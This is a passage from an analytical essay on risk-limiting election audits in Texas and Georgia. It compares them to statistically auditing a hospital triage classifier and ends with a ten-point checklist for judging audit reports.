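Texas held its first mandatory audit in November 2026. The Texas Secretary of State (2026) announced that it would cover the U.S. Senate race. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that the Democrat James Talarico had won that race by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. At that margin, a polling audit with a 5% risk limit needs about 420 ballots on average, out of roughly 10 million. The Secretary of State promised a 10-digit seed, while Radcliffe describes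 a roll of 20 dice. Either seed would be long enough, but the audit report should explain the difference.

### Georgia, from one race to twenty

Georgia has done the most counting by hand. Its 2020 presidential race had a margin of 0.3%, and the state decided that the most efficient audit was to count every ballot. According to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020), audit boards in all 159 counties counted just over 5 million ballots in 41,881 batches and confirmed that Joe Biden had won. If officials had been able to match each ballot to its cast vote record, a comparison audit at this margin would have needed about 2,000 ballots.

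State officials said at the time that the full count also found about 5,900 ballots that four counties had left out, partly because staff hadn't uploaded some memory cards. Adding them reduced Biden's lead but didn't reverse it.

Since then Georgia has drawn batches at random, counted each one by hand and compared the total with the machine's. In the 2024 presidential race, 381 of the 442 batches matched exactly, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024). In 2025, an audit of a party primary for the Public Service Commission covered 328 batches (Georgia CEO's *Georgia's 2025 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2025)). In the June 2026 runoff, the hand count of 401 batches agreed with the machines on more than 99.99% of votes, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces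 Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

Georgia's record 20 audits in November 2026 covered 600 batches with 1,050,204 ballots. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports 1,539,171 "vote opportunities", each of which is one ballot checked for one contest. Officials therefore checked each ballot for only about 1.5 of the audited contests on average. About 0.02% of the checks, or roughly 300, didn't match.

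Officials attribute such differences to human error in the hand count, and they are probably right about most of them, since people lose count of long stacks of paper. But the 99.98% figure does not determine whether an audit succeeded. A few hundred errors are harmless in a race with a lead of 100,000 votes, though they could matter a great deal in a congressional race with a lead of 200 if they all favoured one side. A good report lists the differences by contest and shows which candidate each one helped.

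All these audits used a 5% risk limit, except the 2020 count, which involved no sampling. Georgia Statutes' *Precertification tabulation audits; risk-limiting audits* allowed looser limits of 8% in 2024 and 6% in 2026, and sets a 5% limit from 2028.

### How much reading Georgia's method takes

In 2022 Georgia audited the race for secretary of state, which had a margin of about 9.2% of the ballots cast. Stark compares what officials read with what several methods would be expected to need at a 5% risk limit:

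| Method | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Georgia's audit, as carried out | over 231,000 |
| Batch comparison, expected | about 103,000 |
| ONEAudit, expected | about 1,300 |
| Polling audit, expected | about 700 |

Batch comparison takes a lot of work because officials must count every ballot in a batch to get a single comparison. Georgia's 12,968 batches averaged about 300 ballots each. ONEAudit uses invented records so that officials can pull single ballots instead. It does worse than plain ballot polling here, but Stark thinks a better-tuned test would make it do at least as well.

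The expected figures assume that the machines' batch totals are right, and they measure the work in ballots rather than hours. Fetching 1,300 individual ballots from storage rooms all over Georgia takes longer per ballot than counting through an open box, though surely not more than 150 times longer.

Stark also says the 2022 audit was not risk-limiting, "for a variety of reasons", although the state claims a 5% limit. Reading 231,000 ballots doesn't settle that disagreement, because a risk limit depends on the rules for drawing the sample and stopping the audit, and on whether the paper ballots are trustworthy.

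### Ballots that a machine marked

Voters at Georgia's polling places have made their choices on the touchscreen of a ballot-marking device, which prints them. The printout lists the choices in words and repeats them in a QR code, which the scanner reads. Most Texas counties also use such devices for all voters, according to Verified Voting's *Texas Audit Laws*.

Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Philip Stark argued in a 2020 article, *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters*, that no audit of these printouts can confirm who won. A hacked or misprogrammed device could print a vote for W when the voter touched L. The scanner would then count the printout correctly, and a hand count would agree with the scanner. Only the voter could catch the error, by reading the printout before handing it in.

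Few voters notice and report errors on their printed ballots. Researchers at the University of Michigan ran a mock election in which the ballot-marking device changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked the printout over and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. If real voters behaved the same way and a device switched 1% of votes, moving the margin by two points, about one voter in 1,500 would report a problem.

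The complaint doesn't help much either. The voter can get a fresh ballot, but can't prove which name they touched, so officials can't tell a faulty machine from a forgetful voter or a liar. And even if they believed the voter, they would have no way to work out the correct result for everyone else. (In the Michigan study, far more people caught the error when a poll worker told them to compare the printout with a written list of their choices.)

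Georgia's officials reply that marking ballots by hand causes errors too. In July 2026 a contractor finished checking images of all 1,111,856 ballots from the June runoff. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) presents the result as evidence that marking ballots by hand is risky. Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger said that a ballot is most likely to differ from what the voter intended when the voter marks it by hand.

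He has a point about stray marks and half-filled ovals. But the contractor worked from "ballot image data, batch-level results, and cast vote records" (Enhanced Voting, *Ballot Image Audit Report*, 2026). These are all created after the device prints the ballot, so they can't show whether the device printed what the voter chose.

The QR code is a smaller problem because hand counters read the printed words, so a code that disagreed with the words would show up as a discrepancy. A 2024 law barred the codes from the official count after July 1, 2026, and a special legislative session on the subject was due to begin on June 17, according to News From The States' *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026). Counting from the printed words would let voters check what the scanner reads, but they would still have to look at their ballots.

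The courts haven't settled the argument. Georgia voters and an election-security group sued in 2017, and the case, *Curling v. Raffensperger*, went to trial in January 2024. Judge Amy Totenberg dismissed it in March 2025 because the plaintiffs hadn't shown the kind of personal injury required to sue. She called their concerns about the system's security substantial but didn't rule on whether the machines were good enough.

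### What a compliance audit can and can't do

All of this bears on the compliance audit, which checks whether the paper records are reliable enough to sample. In Stark's procedure, officials do this before the draw. They verify that every physical ballot card is accounted for, that this accounting is consistent with the reported votes, and that the reported subtotals, added together, produce the reported winners. They also need evidence that nobody tampered with the paper in storage.

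The Texas Secretary of State's *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026), a set of training slides for county officials, lists two requirements for an audit: a chain of custody and paper ballots that voters can verify. It advises counties to handle storage and reconciliation carefully during the election, when mistakes are easiest to fix. If a polling place has 812 signatures in its poll book but 809 ballots in its box, officials can look for the other three that evening.

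Some Texas counties use paperless machines for disabled voters who vote from their cars, so there are no paper ballots to sample for those votes. To keep the audit's risk limit, officials have to treat them like missing ballots and count each one against the reported winner.

A compliance audit can show that the ballots in the box are the ones voters handed in. Its logs start after a ballot-marking device has printed the ballot, so it can't show that the device printed the voter's choices correctly. Hand-marked ballots almost entirely avoid this problem, which is why Appel, DeMillo and Stark want most voters to mark their ballots by hand.

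A model audit has a similar gap at the other end. The proofs can show beyond doubt that the committed weights get 3% of the pool wrong, but the audit alone can't show whether the owner uses those weights to answer the hospitals' real queries or switches to a cheaper model.

But here the hospital is better placed than the voter. If it keeps the owner's signed answers, it can demand proofs for a random sample of them. With 149 checks, it has a 95% chance of catching a cheaper model that answers differently for 2% of patients. Unlike a voter with a wrong printout, the hospital also ends up with evidence it can show to others.

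### Fulton County's hand-count records

In Georgia's 2020 hand count, audit boards wrote the totals for each batch on paper sheets, and staff typed the figures into the audit software. The state published the batch figures. Joseph Rossi, a member of the public, checked the figures for Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, and found batches that staff seemed to have entered twice or under the wrong label. Governor Brian Kemp's office reviewed the complaint and in November 2021 sent the State Election Board a list of 36 inconsistencies, harshly criticizing the data as sloppy.

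The board closed the matter in 2023 with a consent order, a settlement in which the county accepted that it had broken the audit rules. According to the order, the inconsistencies came from data-entry errors that staff missed under time pressure, not from intentional misconduct. They affected a small fraction of the votes and didn't change the result.

This episode is easy to confuse with another, from the machine recount that the Trump campaign requested after the hand count. Fulton staff probably scanned more than 3,000 ballots twice in that recount. The board reprimanded the county for this in May 2024 and required a monitor for that year's election. Even if all of those ballots had been for Biden, they would have equaled only about a quarter of his statewide lead.

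In August 2024, a new majority on the board asked the state attorney general to investigate again, and in January 2026 the FBI seized the county's 2020 ballots under a search warrant. Anyone who recounts those ballots now will have to rely on the FBI's custody records as well as the county's.

State officials answer that the first machine count, the hand count and the recount all showed the same winner, and that hand counts are never perfect. The Georgia Secretary of State's *2020 general election risk limiting audit* cites a 2012 study that found hand-count error rates of up to 2%, and reports that the highest rate in any Georgia county was 0.73%. Most counties had no change in their totals.

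This is a fair defence of the result but a weaker one of the records, because people use the hand count to judge the machines, and a batch entered twice can hide a machine error as well as falsely suggest one. However, an outsider could find the mistakes only because the state had published its figures batch by batch.

Georgia later found a way to publish such figures without influencing the count. For its audit of the December 2022 runoff, the state first released only a hash of the ballot manifests and machine batch totals. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Audit Information* explains that people might otherwise have suspected the counters of having a "number to hit".

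In the triage audit, the labels treated as correct serve as the hand count, but they may contain errors. Suppose somebody typed 0.73% of them in wrong, at random. The better classifier, with a true error rate of 3%, would appear to have a rate of 3.7% and still meet the standard. A classifier with a true error rate of 4.5% would appear to have a rate of 5.2% and fail, even though its true rate meets the standard.

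Labeling errors that aren't random can instead make a classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose a classifier gets 2,200 of the 40,000 cases wrong (5.5%), but in 300 of those cases the doctor had seen its answer and copied it into the file. Even a check of the full pool would count only 1,900 errors (4.75%) and pass the classifier. So the doctors who label the cases shouldn't know the classifier's answers, for the same reason that Georgia hid its batch totals. The auditors should also have a second doctor relabel a random sample and publish how often the two doctors disagree.

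### Who chooses the contest

An audit of one race gives direct evidence about that race. The Texas secretary of state chooses which statewide races to audit, under the Texas Election Code's *Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026). Colorado's Department of State also chooses which races to audit, a few days after election day, when it already has a fair idea of the margins. An official who wanted a quick, successful audit could choose a race with a very wide margin.

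Nothing suggests that Texas chose the Senate race for that reason, and the race was an obvious choice. Georgia's 2022 audit looked more awkward because Raffensperger's office was auditing his own re-election. Observers from the Carter Center, a nonprofit that has watched more than 110 elections, reported that the audit confirmed the result.

Auditing only one or two races can catch a general scanner fault, such as a worn sensor, but it can miss a mistake in how staff set up another contest. Officials defend the practice on the grounds that the same scanners read every contest on the ballot, so a general fault would probably show up in whichever one they check. In May 2022, programming errors in DeKalb County, Georgia, left Michelle Long Spears, a candidate for the county commission, with no votes in several precincts. She noticed, the county counted the ballots by hand, and she moved from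 third place to first. An audit of the governor's race could have examined any number of those ballots without finding the error.

Georgia has since taken most of the choice away from the secretary of state. A 2026 law requires audits of five named statewide races and all 14 congressional seats, plus one more state office picked at random. In WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026), Raffensperger describes that last pick as "drawing that out of the hat". A random pick slightly deters tampering in every race that could be drawn. If there are five eligible offices, someone who rigs one of them has an 80% chance that the draw will pick a different one.

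Georgia's risk-limiting audits still leave out local races. In May 2026 the audit covered two of the 1,785 contests that voters had decided. For the rest, the state relies on Enhanced Voting's check of the ballot images, which covered every contest. The check is useful and would probably have exposed the problem in DeKalb County. But the scanners make the images, and Verified Voting's position is that auditors should look at the paper itself, not at anything a computerised system has recorded.

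Choosing which contest to audit corresponds, in a model audit, to choosing what to measure, and owners will naturally suggest the measure on which they do best. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 patients in the triage pool were truly urgent. A classifier could wrongly send 600 of them to the waiting room and raise 600 false alarms among the other 36,000. It would pass with an overall error rate of 3% despite missing 15% of the emergencies, the figure a hospital would most want to know.

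Judging a finished audit includes asking who chose the property tested and whether they had already seen how the model performs on it. The hospitals could follow Georgia and set a list of required measures in advance, with missed emergencies at the top. Drawing one extra measure at random is better than nothing, but auditors can usually test every measure.

The drawback is a larger sample. A draw of 610 cases includes only about 61 urgent ones. Under the earlier stopping rule, a classifier needs at least 144 correct answers in a row to establish an error rate below 5%. Even a flawless classifier would therefore need about 1,440 draws from the whole pool to establish this for urgent cases. Listing the urgent cases separately and sampling from that list would take fewer draws.

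### Audits that can't change anything

A risk limit caps the chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected, so someone must be required to correct it. According to Verified Voting, the Texas statute doesn't specify whether an audit binds the official result or how officials should resolve discrepancies, and since 2025 it no longer requires the audit to come before certification. Pennsylvania's 1980 law also doesn't specify whether the 2% review is binding or could lead to a full recount.

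Radcliffe reports that a full hand recount "may ultimately be ordered" in Texas if necessary. A flow chart in the Texas Secretary of State's training slides ends the audit once the risk calculation gives a yes, which suggests that counties keep reading ballots until then. The margin this time is 12 points, so the audit is unlikely to show whether they would. After a close race, a losing candidate could argue that the evidence is weak, and the state could reply that no law requires the audit to continue.

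Georgia's rules are firmer. Under state regulation, an audit ends once officials have counted all the selected ballots and met the risk limit, and Verified Voting notes that this happens before the results are final. But the statute defines the risk limit as the largest chance that a wrong outcome "is not detected or corrected". Read literally, that definition allows an audit to detect a wrong outcome and leave it in place, while the definition in the research literature requires the outcome to be corrected.

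Georgia's decision in 2020 to certify its machine count instead of its hand count also surprised some people. Biden led by 12,670 votes in the certified machine count and by 12,284 in the hand count. The decision is defensible, since the audit had confirmed the winner and scanners are usually more accurate than tired people. If the hand count had shown a different winner, it would have had to replace the machine count.

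Where officials can stop whenever they like, they may just publish the measured risk, which is roughly 1 divided by the running product described earlier. A product of 12.5 gives a measured risk of 8%. This figure describes the evidence so far, but publishing it doesn't limit the risk of accepting a wrong outcome unless officials must count more ballots when the figure is high.

The measured risk also depends heavily on the statistical test. Officials in Kalamazoo, Michigan, drew 40 ballots in a 2018 pilot and reported a measured risk of 3.7%. Stark lists results from other tests on the same ballots, with averages ranging from 0.3% to 42%. The tests differ in how efficiently they use the data. Trying them all and publishing the lowest figure is, in effect, drawing new samples until one gives a low figure, so the plan has to name the test before the dice roll.

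Before anyone draws the seed, the hospitals' contracts should state what happens if the triage classifier fails, because afterwards the owner will have a strong incentive to call the failure a technicality. If the audit comes after the classifier has handled 40,000 patients, a model with an 8% error rate has already made 3,200 mistakes, 1,200 more than the standard would have tolerated, and failing the audit won't undo them. Auditing before the hospitals sign or renew is the equivalent of auditing an election before certification.

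The contract could also require the owner to tell every client about a failure and to withdraw the claimed error rate from its advertising. Without some such duty, the owner can gain a certificate from an audit but has very little to lose.

### Whether anyone is convinced

Officials often give public confidence as the reason for auditing. Raffensperger told WSB-TV that he stood by the accuracy of the November 2026 results and was running the 20 audits anyway, in the spirit of Ronald Reagan's "trust but verify". The MIT Election Lab also writes that audits can instill trust in close elections.

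There is little evidence for this. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), Asmita Dalela, Oksana Kulyk and Carsten Schürmann questioned 105 people in the United States about audits of hypothetical elections. The participants felt less confident once they learned how many ballots the auditors had read. When the margin is wide, auditors read very few ballots, which seems careless to someone who doesn't know the statistics. The reactions in Texas fit this finding well.

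Radcliffe reports that the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan called the audit there "worse than useless" because it covers only a fraction of the votes, and that the podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit". Both want a full hand count. At a 12-point margin, a full count would add almost nothing to the evidence about who won, but it would resolve a doubt that evidently remains after a sample of 420 ballots.

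Some of what they ask for is beyond the scope of any ballot audit. Logan wants officials to check voters' citizenship and addresses, but a sample of ballots can't show whether the people who cast them were eligible. Oltmann's demand that the state publish every custody record is more reasonable, because a compliance audit needs those records and outsiders should be able to read them.

Which side won seems to affect voters' confidence in an election far more than any audit does. In Pew Research Center surveys, 21% of Trump voters thought officials had run the 2020 election well, and 93% thought so of the 2024 election. Among Democratic voters, the share fell from 94% to 84%. Georgia counted every presidential ballot by hand in 2020 and only a sample in 2024. These survey figures are national and don't isolate the effect of audits, but if audits did much to reassure losing voters, more Trump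 voters should have thought the 2020 election was run well.

In November 2026 the Election Truth Alliance, an advocacy group that doubts the 2024 results, published an attack on the swing states' audits of that election. Griffiths (2026) complains in *Auditing the Audits* that the officials who run an election usually also certify its integrity, whereas listed companies must hire licensed outside auditors. The complaint is fair, although the group's suspicions about 2024 are not evidence of anything. Georgia has partly addressed the complaint by having VotingWorks, a nonprofit that makes audit software, conduct the 2026 audits, although the secretary of state commissioned the work.

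Outsiders who read a model audit will probably have the same first reaction to the numbers as the voters of Texas, even though they are fewer and more expert, and a hospital's purchasing department has no party loyalty at stake. "We tested 149 of 40,000 patients" sounds negligent, even when the statistics are sound and the model's owner had filed an answer for all 40,000 beforehand. The auditors might do better to say first that a classifier that fails the standard had at most a 5% chance of passing the audit.

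They could also offer to extend the sample for anyone who doubts it. If a patients' group asks for another 500 cases and pays for the proofs, the auditors can continue the same numbered draw from the same seed. The risk limit still holds as long as a bad result from the extra cases also counts.

### A checklist for reading an audit report

These questions apply to both kinds of audit. If a report leaves several of them unanswered, the result may still be sound, but the report gives outsiders little reason to think so.

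1. What exactly did the audit confirm? Look for one named contest or one measured property, with a risk limit. "The system is accurate" is too vague to test.

2. Who chose that contest or property, and what did they know about the likely result when they chose it?

3. Why should anyone trust the paper or the labels? An election report should cover custody, seals and the match with the poll books, and should say how many voters used ballot-marking devices. A model report should describe where the labels came from and how often a second expert disagreed.

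4. Do the dates show that the list, the results or weights, and the statistical test were all final before the seed existed?

5. Can a stranger recompute the sample from the published seed and list?

6. How many items did the auditors examine, and what was every discrepancy? Be wary of a single percentage, and of "human error" without a second look at the item.

7. What would have happened if the evidence had stayed weak? The answer should name a rule and a person with a duty to follow it.

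8. Did the audit finish before the result took effect?

9. How many earlier attempts were there? For a model this includes failed audits of older versions.

10. Is the thing in use the thing that passed? For a classifier, the hospital needs spot checks of live answers against the commitment. For an election, check that the winner the state certified is the one the audit confirmed.
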